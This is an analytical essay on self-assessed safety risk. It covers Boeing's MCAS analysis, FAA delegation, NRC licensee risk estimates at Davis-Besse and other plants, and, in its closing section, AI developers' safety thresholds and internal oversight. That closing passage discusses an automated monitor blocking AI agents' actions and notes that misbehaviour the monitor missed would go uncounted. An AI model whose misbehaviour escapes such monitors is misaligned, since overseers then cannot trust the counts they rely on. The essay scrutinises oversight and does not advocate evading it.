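An internal Boeing analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft might have caught the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined one worst case, the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other. Boeing already regarded that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But a worst case covers milder cases only if the defences against it also work for them. Two simultaneous sensor failures can be acceptable because they are so rare, but that reasoning does not cover a single failure, which is much more common and which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

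#### Repeated activation

Boeing also concluded that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each activation.

This holds only if the crew undoes the whole movement. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots move it back by 2. After four rounds, the stabiliser is 2 degrees out of position before the fifth activation begins, and it ends up 4.5 degrees out. The pilots have reacted every time, perhaps promptly, and the aircraft is still becoming harder to control. (The 2 degrees is invented.)

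The flight recorders show that MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations, which they only partly reversed. The Ethiopian captain fully reversed the second MCAS movement but only partly reversed the first, so the aircraft remained out of trim. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches, as the emergency procedure required, but still had to pull on the column to stay level. Recorder data suggest that they later switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

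On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew saved the same aircraft after the same sensor fault. They noticed the automatic movement after several activations and used the cutout switches. They then turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return, switched the trim off again and flew on to their destination using the hand wheel. The response Boeing had assumed was therefore possible, but this crew took longer than Boeing had assumed, and two other crews with the same kind of failure did not manage it.

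### The assumption that carried the result

Most of Boeing's conclusions about MCAS depended on the crew responding quickly and correctly.

| Boeing's conclusion | What changes if the crew responds late or incompletely |
|---|---|
| An unwanted activation is major | The crew may lose control, which makes it catastrophic |
| MCAS can rely on one sensor | The ban on catastrophic single failures applies |
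| Repeated activation is no worse than one | Each activation can start from a worse position |
| The stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees before the crew responds | It can move more than twice as far in a single activation |

The sensor's failure rate mattered much less. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours, well within the limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major failure. If each false reading would lead to a crash unless the pilots intervened, they would have to succeed at least 999 times out of 1,000 to keep crashes from this cause to no more than one in a billion flight hours. Boeing had no data that could support such a figure, and it did not need any for a failure classed as major.

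A catastrophic classification would also have ruled out the single-sensor design, regardless of the estimated probability of failure. Boeing would probably have had to make MCAS compare both sensors, or limit how far in total it could move the stabiliser. JATR noted that MCAS had neither protection. It also found that relying on pilots as the main defence, before trying to remove the hazard or add protection, went against Boeing's instructions for safe design.

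JATR knew which failure had caused the crashes and examined the related assumptions most closely. An equally long review of a part of the aircraft that played no role in the crashes might also have found untested assumptions, along with cautious choices that made the design safer than it needed to be. The findings are therefore good evidence of how the MCAS analysis went wrong, but weaker evidence that Boeing's analyses were generally biased toward approval.

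### What the FAA knew

The way Boeing described MCAS is more direct evidence of a motive. In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to present it. According to an email summarising the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The House Committee reports that they planned to keep the name MCAS internally but describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. They consulted a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA, who agreed with the plan.

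Boeing denies concealing MCAS. It told the committee in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, by name and as a "new" system. MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim system. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS's existence from regulators, but criticizes how Boeing presented the function. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

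JATR, which had no partisan interest, also found that the FAA knew of MCAS but lacked the details. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. None of the documents Boeing had to submit would have shown FAA engineers which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, but the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal files. The summary arrived too late to influence the design, and Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

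The FAA officials who decide on pilot training also lacked information. In early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds, Boeing removed mention of MCAS from the draft crew manual. It had told the FAA that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That was a fair description of when MCAS was supposed to work, since airliners rarely come close to a stall. But a faulty sensor could activate it in routine flight, and pilots who had never heard of it would have to recognise what was happening.

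JATR believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for an issue paper, a formal document for working through a novel feature. Working through it would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. JATR thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out.

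### Pressure on unit members

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. According to the House Committee, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure". FAA rules require an ODA to keep its unit members free from such pressure. The FAA also made a formal finding about undue pressure after conducting its own interviews with Boeing's unit members, and JATR saw signs of it on the MAX programme.

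A figure as high as 39% is hard to blame on a few bad managers. But the survey doesn't show how many unit members changed a finding because of the pressure, or whether anyone did so on MCAS. The 39% could overstate the pressure's influence, since an engineer might feel pressured and still refuse to sign. It could also be too low, because pressure can work without anyone noticing it, for example if people with doubts stop raising them.

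The committee found that unit members sometimes raised safety concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, because nothing required them to. The FAA had already seen a related problem among the unit's managers. Its settlement with Boeing, which took effect in 2016, barred the two most senior people in the ODA from advocating for the company.

Many FAA employees also had doubts about the arrangement. In a survey that a contractor reported in February 2020, 54% of employees in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the FAA was affecting safety. They answered after two crashes had brought public criticism of delegation, so some may have been more critical than they would have been in 2016.

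### The FAA's risk calculation after the Lion Air crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had to decide whether the remaining MAX aircraft could keep flying while Boeing changed the software. It estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. That would be one every two years from a single cause, if they were spread evenly over 30 years.

The FAA still let the aircraft fly, but it did not intend to leave the fault in place for the life of the fleet. According to JATR, the FAA uses such calculations to judge how quickly a fault must be corrected. It estimates the risk that will build up before the correction and compares it with a guideline.

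Suppose the fleet will fly 1% of its lifetime hours before the new software is ready. The expected number of crashes in that period is 1% of the lifetime figure of 15, or 0.15. If a warning to pilots prevents nine of every ten crashes, the number falls to 0.015, and the aircraft might reasonably stay in service. These inputs are invented, but any calculation of this kind needs a figure for how often crews will fail to recover. If they fail five times as often as the analyst assumes, the expected number of crashes is five times as high.

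The FAA relied on a warning to pilots. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered a flight manual change that added a description of the signs of a faulty sensor and instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The order did not mention MCAS, and neither did the bulletin Boeing had sent to airlines the day before. Boeing explained the function to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more information. In January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training were still valid.

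So the interim safety measure depended on much the same assumption as the original analysis, that pilots would recognise the failure and carry out the right procedure in time. The Lion Air crash was already evidence against that assumption, and the FAA had older evidence too. After an airliner crashed in 2005, the FAA ordered crews to put on their oxygen masks as soon as the cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a major US airline's 737 when the warning went off, and the crew did not put on their masks.

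The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened 132 days after the first. A second crash makes a very low interim risk much less believable, though it does not prove the estimate wrong, since even an event with a probability of 1 in 50 sometimes occurs. JATR recommended that after a fatal accident the FAA consider cutting the risk it accepts while waiting for a correction to between 10% and 25% of the usual guideline. That would shorten the permitted wait, but it would not help if the assumption about pilots were wrong by more than the same factor of 4 to 10.

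The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019.

### The 787 battery

Boeing had also underestimated the risk of a lithium battery fire on the 787 Dreamliner, which entered service in 2011. Boeing's analysis had treated such a fire as extremely rare, but by mid-January 2013 batteries had ignited twice, and regulators grounded the fleet worldwide. The planes stayed grounded for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a titanium box that could contain a fire.

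Two failures in a young fleet are strong evidence against a very low estimate. If the true rate were one in 10 million flight hours, the expected number of failures in a fleet's first 100,000 hours would be 0.01, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 20,000. Two failures could still be bad luck, but the estimate is far more likely to have been wrong. This is one of the few cases in which ordinary service could test an aviation risk estimate within months.

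The NTSB investigated one of the fires, on a Japan Airlines aircraft in Boston. According to the House Committee, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete because it had not considered the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell. The NTSB also blamed the FAA, whose review had missed the omission. Boeing made a similar error with MCAS when it considered the failure but underrated its consequences. Unlike the MCAS assessment, though, the battery assessment did not depend on pilots reacting quickly.

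### Did delegation cause the failure?

The case against delegation consists of four claims:

1. The FAA gave Boeing the authority to approve the MCAS safety documents.
2. Boeing's unit members were badly placed to challenge the analysis.
3. FAA engineers would have found the problem if they had kept the work.
4. Boeing would then have built a safer system.

The transfer of the documents is well established, and the evidence about the unit members is fairly strong. They worked for Boeing, many reported pressure, and at least one agreed to the plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing function. An independent engineer might still have approved the same papers. The four-second reaction time and the assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, so rejecting the analysis would have taken unusual persistence.

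The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that FAA engineers would have found the problem. JATR believed that their involvement would likely have led to design changes that improved safety. But the engineers would have needed time to examine MCAS and enough information to understand it. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, and after the Lion Air crash an FAA draft review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the safety document effectively without other material. The 787 battery case also weakens the claim, because the FAA reviewed that assessment and missed the flaw.

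Even if a specialist had found the problem, FAA managers could have overruled them. The House Committee describes two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, in which managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. The FAA had not delegated those decisions, which shows that a regulator can be too accommodating even when it does the work itself.

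Aviation's safety record, which defenders of delegation cite, is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. The FAA has delegated certification work for decades, and by 2019 airliners worldwide were averaging one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. But better training, air traffic control and maintenance also contributed to this record, and most flights used aircraft whose designs had been in service for years. The overall crash rate is therefore weak evidence of how well delegation works for a new function that few people outside the manufacturer understand.

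A related defence is that withheld or scattered information caused the failure, and that any regulator would have been helpless without it. This is partly right, but it is also partly an argument against the way the FAA delegated. Delegation did not create Boeing's reasons to play down MCAS, but it made the omissions easier to miss, because an engineer who has handed over approval of a document may never learn that details are missing. An engineer who still has to approve it can refuse to sign until they arrive.

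Foreign regulators also accepted the MAX, including the European and Canadian authorities, which JATR notes had both reviewed parts of the certification work before the crashes. Their acceptance would be strong evidence for Boeing's analysis if they had examined MCAS independently. But Boeing's staff had planned to describe MCAS to the European agency, too, as an addition to Speed Trim, and regulators who receive the same incomplete description can easily make the same mistake. The European agency had recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures for certification, but Boeing kept it as an internal document.

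JATR held that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator is adequately involved. That fits the evidence better than the claim that delegation alone caused the crashes. If the FAA had kept the MCAS documents instead of delegating them, and changed nothing else, its engineers would have been more likely to question the four-second assumption, but probably still unlikely to do so. They would also have needed the details of the low-speed version, enough experienced staff to study them, and managers willing to delay the aircraft over an assumption that the agency's own guidance allowed.

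## Risk numbers produced by nuclear licensees

The NRC runs its own risk model of each US reactor, so it has its own figures to compare with those of licensees, whereas the FAA had none to compare with Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The NRC and licensees argue over how dangerous particular faults were. Both sides' numbers are available for some of these disputes, and the licensee's number is usually lower.

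### What a low number gains

The threshold of one in a million for a "small" increase in core damage frequency is the lowest of several in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998 for licence changes supported by a PRA. The NRC uses similar thresholds when its inspectors find that a licensee's poor work has degraded equipment, and it colour-codes each finding by the size of the increase.

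The licence bands below come from *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The colours come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026).

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Request for a licence change | Inspection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 in a million | NRC generally considers it without further analysis | Green (very low significance) |
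| 1 to 10 in a million | NRC considers it but wants more analysis | White (low) |
| 10 to 100 in a million | NRC generally refuses | Yellow (moderate) |
| Above 100 in a million | NRC generally refuses | Red (high) |

A second set of bands, each ten times lower, applies to large early releases of radioactivity. A colour above green leads to extra inspections, which the NRC bills to the licensee.

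Licensees can also use low risk estimates to get more time for repairs. A plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, state how long it may run with a piece of safety equipment out of service. When a licensee asked for a longer period, an increase of more than 1 in 2 million in the probability of core damage was unacceptable under the guidance that GAO describes.

When one of the two diesel generators at the example plant from the first section is dismantled for repair, the chance of having no generator during a power loss rises from about 0.001 to 0.03. That adds 0.028 × 0.029 × 0.1, or 81 in a million per year, to the core damage frequency, so the plant uses up its allowance of 1 in 2 million in a little over two days. The allowed repair time is inversely proportional to the estimated increase in risk, so it doubles to four and a half days if the analysts judge that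 the crew fails only 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 10.

Under NRC rule 10 CFR 50.69, a licensee can also use a risk-informed process to sort its equipment by safety significance. The NRC doesn't allow changes to the requirements for highly significant items, but the licensee can relax the special treatment of the others, which saves money for as long as the plant runs.

### How a finding changes colour

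Suppose inspectors learn that bad maintenance had left one of the two generators broken for 60 days without anyone noticing. The extra risk was 81 in a million per year, but it lasted 60 days out of 365, so the increase averaged over the year is 13 in a million, which makes the finding Yellow.

The licensee now argues that its crews would fail to restore power 7 times in 100, not 10 as the NRC assumes. The increase falls to 9 in a million, and the finding is White. The licensee could get the same result by showing that the generator had been broken for only 40 days. It would need a much larger correction, by a factor of 13, to reach Green.

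During a 24-hour test at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina in November 2022, a fuel pipe on one of the emergency generators began to leak after two and a half hours. According to Dominion Energy (2023), the plant's owner, staff stopped the generator three and a half hours later, when the leak had reached 4,000 drops a minute. The NRC issued a preliminary Yellow finding in October 2023. AP's *South Carolina Nuclear Plant’s Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials* reports that the agency reduced it to White that December, after Dominion showed that the generator could still run for six hours in an emergency.

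The argument has merit, because the grid often comes back within six hours and the reactor fuel gives off less heat over time, so a generator that runs for six hours is much better than one that never starts. But plant staff had found cracks and leaks in the generator fuel piping at least five times in two decades, and the credit for six hours assumes that the next crack will grow no faster than the last one did.

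### Who checks the numbers

An industry peer review is usually the first outside review of a licensee's PRA. A team of PRA engineers, mostly from other nuclear companies and consultancies, compares the model with a standard written by two engineering societies, ASME and the American Nuclear Society, and lists the shortcomings. The NRC endorses this standard in Regulatory Guide 1.200, which explains how to decide whether a PRA is good enough for regulatory use. Owners' groups, which are associations of companies with the same type of reactor, typically organise the reviews, and the licensees pay for them.

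Reviewers must not have worked on the PRA they review, and they know where analysts tend to take shortcuts. They examine the methods and samples of the work but don't build their own model. They also belong to the same industry as the licensee, and an engineer who reviews another plant's PRA one year may have her own reviewed by that plant's engineers the next. The NRC relies on the peer review so that its own staff can concentrate on the assumptions that matter most for a particular request. If the reviewers and the licensee overlook the same problem, NRC staff may therefore not look for it.

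The NRC's own plant models provide a stronger check. Idaho National Laboratory maintains them with funding from the NRC, which gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. The models use standard methods and industry-wide failure rates, which makes it harder for one licensee's favourable choices to influence the results. But much of the information about how a plant is built and operated still comes from the licensee. Analysts also compare the NRC's models with the licensees' PRAs and investigate the differences, which corrects mistakes in both but makes them less independent of each other.

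The two sides meet when an inspection finding might be worse than Green. According to the NRC, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. An inspector screens the problem with a set of questions. If it doesn't come out as Green, a review board of NRC staff normally agrees on what the licensee did wrong and how to assess it.
2. NRC risk analysts estimate the increase in risk, and a panel of NRC managers chooses a preliminary colour.
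3. If that colour is above Green, the licensee can present further evidence at a public conference or in writing.
4. The panel decides on the final colour, which the licensee may appeal. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

The NRC and the licensee each pay for their own analysts, so two sides contest the finding, which never happened with the MAX. The contest is lopsided, because the licensee has a reason to bring evidence that a White finding should be Green, but nobody outside the NRC has a formal opportunity to show that a Green finding should be White. If the panel settles on Green, that decision is final. The company in an earlier example created the same weakness when it rechecked only the engineers who had reported a flaw. Inspectors who disagree with a screening result can ask the review board to change it in either direction, which helps, but they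 have less time and fewer staff to make their case than a licensee facing a Yellow finding.

### The plant studies of the 1990s

In 1988 the NRC asked every licensee to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The licensees responded with risk studies of their own plants and submitted most of them in the early 1990s. The highest core damage frequency in these studies was more than 100 times the lowest.

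Real differences between plants explain some, but not all, of the variation in their risk estimates. One plant may have a spare water supply that another lacks, and a site in a region with frequent storms will lose outside power more often. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000), an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, compared nearly identical reactors. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas share a standard design, yet in their owners' studies some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway.

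This spread shows how much discretion analysts had, but not whether they favoured high or low estimates. The licensees wrote these studies before Regulatory Guide 1.174 existed, when they had less to gain from a low number than they would later. The comparison does establish that competent teams could study nearly the same machine and reach estimates that differed by a factor of ten. A licensee that later needed to lower its estimate by a third to change a finding's colour, as in the example above, could easily have done so within the range of accepted practice.

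Lochbaum also objected that the studies generally assumed that plants complied with safety requirements, that they had no hidden design errors, and that the reactor vessel would not fail. An analyst could defend each assumption, since there was little data on vessel failures and no obvious way to count unknown design errors. But all three lower the estimated risk. Within two years, the reactor vessel at a plant in Ohio came close to failing.

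### Licensee and NRC values side by side

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compared licensees' risk estimates with the NRC's for ten Yellow and Red findings since 2000. On average, the licensee's estimate was 12.7% of the NRC's. The two were closest for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where workers had routinely drained the suction pipes of emergency cooling pumps, and the licensee's estimate was half the NRC's.

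Lochbaum compares this with an older set of estimates. In 1982 the NRC published risk estimates for 52 serious events from 1969 to 1979, and the industry produced its own. For the ten worst events, the industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. Lochbaum concludes that the gap barely narrowed over the following decades, although the models and data improved greatly.

The older average is misleading, though, because one of the ten events was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That accident damaged the core, so both sides put its probability at 100%. If the average of all ten is 11.8%, the average of the other nine is about 2%. The gap therefore fell from a factor of about 50 to about 8, a large improvement.

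The ten recent findings are also a biased sample, because the NRC's own high estimates made them Yellow or Red. Suppose 100 findings each truly raised the core damage frequency by 5 in a million. The NRC and the licensees estimate the increases independently, and each side puts ten findings five times too high, ten five times too low, and the rest right. Neither side errs high more often than low. The NRC will rate ten findings Yellow, all by mistake, and the licensees' figures for those ten will average about a quarter of the NRC's. Larger random errors would widen the gap. The sample also leaves out cases like V.C. Summer, where the licensee persuaded the NRC to accept a less severe colour.

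The licensees' numbers in these disputes still deserve suspicion. In the older comparison, the industry's estimate was not above the NRC's for any of the 52 events, whereas random errors would probably have put at least a few above it. But nobody knows the true values, so the NRC's models may have been too pessimistic. A better test would collect both sides' estimates for a random set of faults before either side knew which colour rating was at stake. It would show whether the licensees' figures are low in general or only in the cases that the NRC considers serious.

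### Davis-Besse

Metal tubes pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, called the vessel head, and hold the drive mechanisms for the control rods. In 2001, cracks were found in such tubes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. A tube that cracked most of the way around could shoot out of the head, and the reactor would lose its cooling water through the hole. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait.

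FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to delay an inspection that required a shutdown until the end of March 2002, when it had planned to stop for refuelling anyway. The NRC had good reasons to refuse. According to GAO, all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September 2001 the NRC's staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles in the agency's guidance, and the agency later drafted a shutdown order.

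At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube came out, and to shut down by 16 February. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The agency accepted them within days, and learned only afterwards that the operator would also have other duties.

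#### The estimate

The NRC calculated the added risk of core damage by multiplying two numbers. The agency estimated, partly from FirstEnergy's information, that a cracked tube would cause a loss of cooling water about once in 50 years. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such a loss would lead to core damage, 1 in 370. The product is an increase of 54 in a million per year. For the seven weeks of delay, the NRC arrived at 5 in a million, although a simple proportion gives about 7.

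This result exceeded the NRC's own limits. The yearly increase was more than five times the level at which the agency would generally refuse a licence change, and the seven-week figure was ten times the limit for relaxing technical specifications. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and because the agency had at times allowed much higher risks elsewhere. In its reply to GAO's draft, the NRC (2004) said it was "not factually correct" that its estimate exceeded generally accepted levels. It disputed which figure it had used, but GAO found the figure of 5 in a million in the NRC's December 2002 assessment and found no records to support the agency's later account.

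Part of the confusion may come from the units. The figure of five in a million was for seven weeks, while the NRC's bands for licence changes are for a year of operation. Compared directly with those bands, the figure looks acceptable because it falls in the range that the NRC will consider.

#### What the estimate left out

When the plant finally shut down, staff found cracks and also discovered that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel of the vessel head. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was left to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

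The NRC's estimate had covered the risk of a tube breaking off but ignored corrosion. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, found that the staff evidently expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave a harmless dry deposit. French plants had already found corrosion of this kind in the previous decade, and an internal NRC memo of 1994 noted that a leak could corrode the head. The agency had set the matter aside because some analyses suggested that the corrosion would take six to nine years to threaten the structure, but by 2001 seven years had passed since the memo.

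The NRC had also not calculated the uncertainty of its estimate. The consultants believed the range would have been so wide that the estimate would be of questionable value.

In a later analysis, the NRC put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000, more than a hundred times the yearly figure it had used in 2001. The comparison is harsh on the 2001 figure, because the later analysis included faults in some of the plant's pumps and in its water recirculation system that the 2001 calculation left out. But those faults also point to a weakness in FirstEnergy's half of the calculation, the 1 in 370 chance that a burst vessel head would lead to core damage. Even if the head had been certain to burst that year, FirstEnergy's number would have put the chance of core damage below 3 in 1,000, so the backup systems must have been in worse shape than it implied.

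#### What the number did

Officials gave GAO conflicting accounts of how much the estimate mattered. Some said they had accepted the February date largely because of it. One said he had ignored it, and another had wanted the shutdown because the data were too limited to support any estimate. The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files to settle the question.

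In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the vessel head, and it paid $28 million. The NRC's role is more useful for judging the value of separate estimates. The agency's own analysts produced a risk estimate that was above its limits even without accounting for the corrosion, but the agency still let the plant run. A regulator's estimate does little good if the people who receive it can decide afterwards which limit applies.

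### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

Analysts at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) produced an alarming estimate for its Fukushima Daiichi plant, but managers did not act on it.

In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami could originate anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008 TEPCO applied this finding to its Fukushima Daiichi plant and calculated that water could rise to 15.7 metres there. The plant was designed for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, and four of its reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. That July, a senior manager decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and TEPCO built no new sea defences in the meantime. Inquiries later found that the company reported the 15.7-metre estimate to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of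 roughly that height flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO's managers could argue for waiting because experts disagreed about whether it was realistic to move an earthquake, as the calculation did, from one part of the trench to another where none had been observed. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in 2025. The real earthquake was far stronger than the one in the calculation, so a wall designed for the calculated wave might not have kept the water out, but watertight doors or a generator on higher ground might still have helped.

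It was not unreasonable for TEPCO to ask for another opinion, but it would probably not have sent a result of 4 metres to outside experts for years of further study. The company's official estimate stayed low because the unwelcome result was still under review when the tsunami struck. Nobody had to make a false calculation to keep it low. The NRC's arrangement would have helped only if NRC staff had seen the result or calculated a similar one.

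### What risk studies have achieved

The industry's best reply is that PRAs have found real dangers that older methods missed. The first large American PRA, published in 1975, found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks engineers had concentrated on. Four years later, a stuck valve and a confused crew caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant studies of the 1990s led many licensees to change their equipment or procedures. A company that only wanted a low number would have had little reason to look for such weaknesses, although finding and fixing one also lowers the number.

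Outside checks have also caught errors. In 2010 the NRC gave the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska a Yellow finding for inadequate flood plans. The owner disputed how serious the problem was but strengthened the defences. In June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant, and the reactor, which was already shut down for refuelling, stayed safe. Inspectors had found the problem by going to look at the flood barriers. Relying on a risk model alone would have meant assuming that the barriers worked.

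NEI, the industry's trade association, adds that better data and methods have removed unnecessary conservatism from PRAs over the decades. That is probably true of many individual numbers, but licensees have more reason to look for estimates that are too high than for ones that are too low, so these corrections don't show that the original estimates were too high on balance.

### Fewer inspections since 2025

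The NRC is now reducing the inspections that test whether plants match their models. In May 2025 the president ordered it to cut unnecessary burdens on licensees. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, with others already approved, reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports a drop from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026.

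The plan keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. It eliminates the separate procedure for flood protection and moves its contents into two others, and it shortens the review of boric acid corrosion, the cause of the damage at Davis-Besse. But it adds an optional check for inspectors on whether a plant keeps its PRA consistent with its actual equipment.

The NRC's staff justified the cuts by citing 25 years of improving performance. Findings worse than Green have been about 70% rarer since 2015 than in the years before, and events the agency classes as possible accident precursors have fallen by about 60%. Both measures depend partly on the models. The staff attribute much of the fall in findings to plant modifications that make equipment failures less risky. If a plant has added a pump, the same generator failure now gets a lower risk estimate and perhaps a Green finding. The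 plant may well be safer, but only if the pump works as well as it does in the model.

Emergency shutdowns are better evidence because counting them requires no model. Since 2020 there have been about half as many per year as in 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. They are a good sign of how well a plant runs from day to day, but weaker evidence of slow damage where nobody looks. Davis-Besse's reputation as a good performer had led to fewer inspections while its vessel head corroded.

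The staff also paid particular attention to inspection procedures that rarely found anything significant. A procedure may find little because the plants are in good order or because inspectors rarely use it properly. Before the discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC had dropped its procedure for checking corrosion control on the grounds that inspectors rarely carried it out.

As a safeguard, the commissioners required the staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, and allowed them to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Whether this works depends on how soon the staff would notice a decline. The hole at Davis-Besse had probably been growing for several years before anyone saw it.

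Risk estimates may come to matter more in licensing. Power Magazine reports that a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would allow more risk-informed alternatives to long-standing fixed requirements. The agency is also speeding up its reviews of licence changes, and NEI (2025) expected in industry slides that some would take as little as 12 weeks. Shorter reviews leave less time to question a figure such as FirstEnergy's 1 in 370, which the NRC took from the company and multiplied into its own estimate. They need not be worse reviews if the request is simple.

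## What AI developers claim about their own systems, and what outside reviewers found

The NRC can compare a licensee's risk estimate with its own. Outsiders can rarely do this with an AI developer's estimate, because the companies keep most of the data private. One exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the year and a half before October 2025. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, the level at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

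### What the developers promise to measure

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have safety frameworks, but their thresholds measure different things. The table gives one example from each company, taken from Anthropic's 2026 policy and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

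| Developer | Example of a threshold | What the company needs to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | An estimate of the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | AI delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | An estimate of the pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The same, and a view on what "substantially" means |
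| Meta | The model would uniquely enable an attack with catastrophic results | Tests and expert judgement |
| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more of the restricted biology requests in a test | A test score |

A developer whose AI had doubled the pace of research would be at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's higher one. The doubling might still trigger some safeguards at OpenAI, which has a lower threshold for a model that helps each researcher about as much as a capable engineering assistant would. Nobody could say with confidence whether the developer had reached Google DeepMind's threshold. xAI's is the easiest to check, but it covers how often the model complies with a request, not how much harm would follow.

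In every case, people inside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, Anthropic's policy gives a chance to veto major advances in capability to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board. In the policy, Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, but commits only to "work towards a practice of" getting public outside reviews of these reports. The company can change the policy at any time.

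In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude does, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Anthropic used its own models to assign these ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. Ratings that are too low would be more worrying than ratings that are too high, because they would make Anthropic look further from full automation than it is. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks.

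Anthropic also reported that an automated monitor had blocked over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August, or about one in 47,000. This count includes only the actions the monitor caught, so the share would be small if the agents rarely misbehaved, but also if the monitor missed most of their misbehavior.

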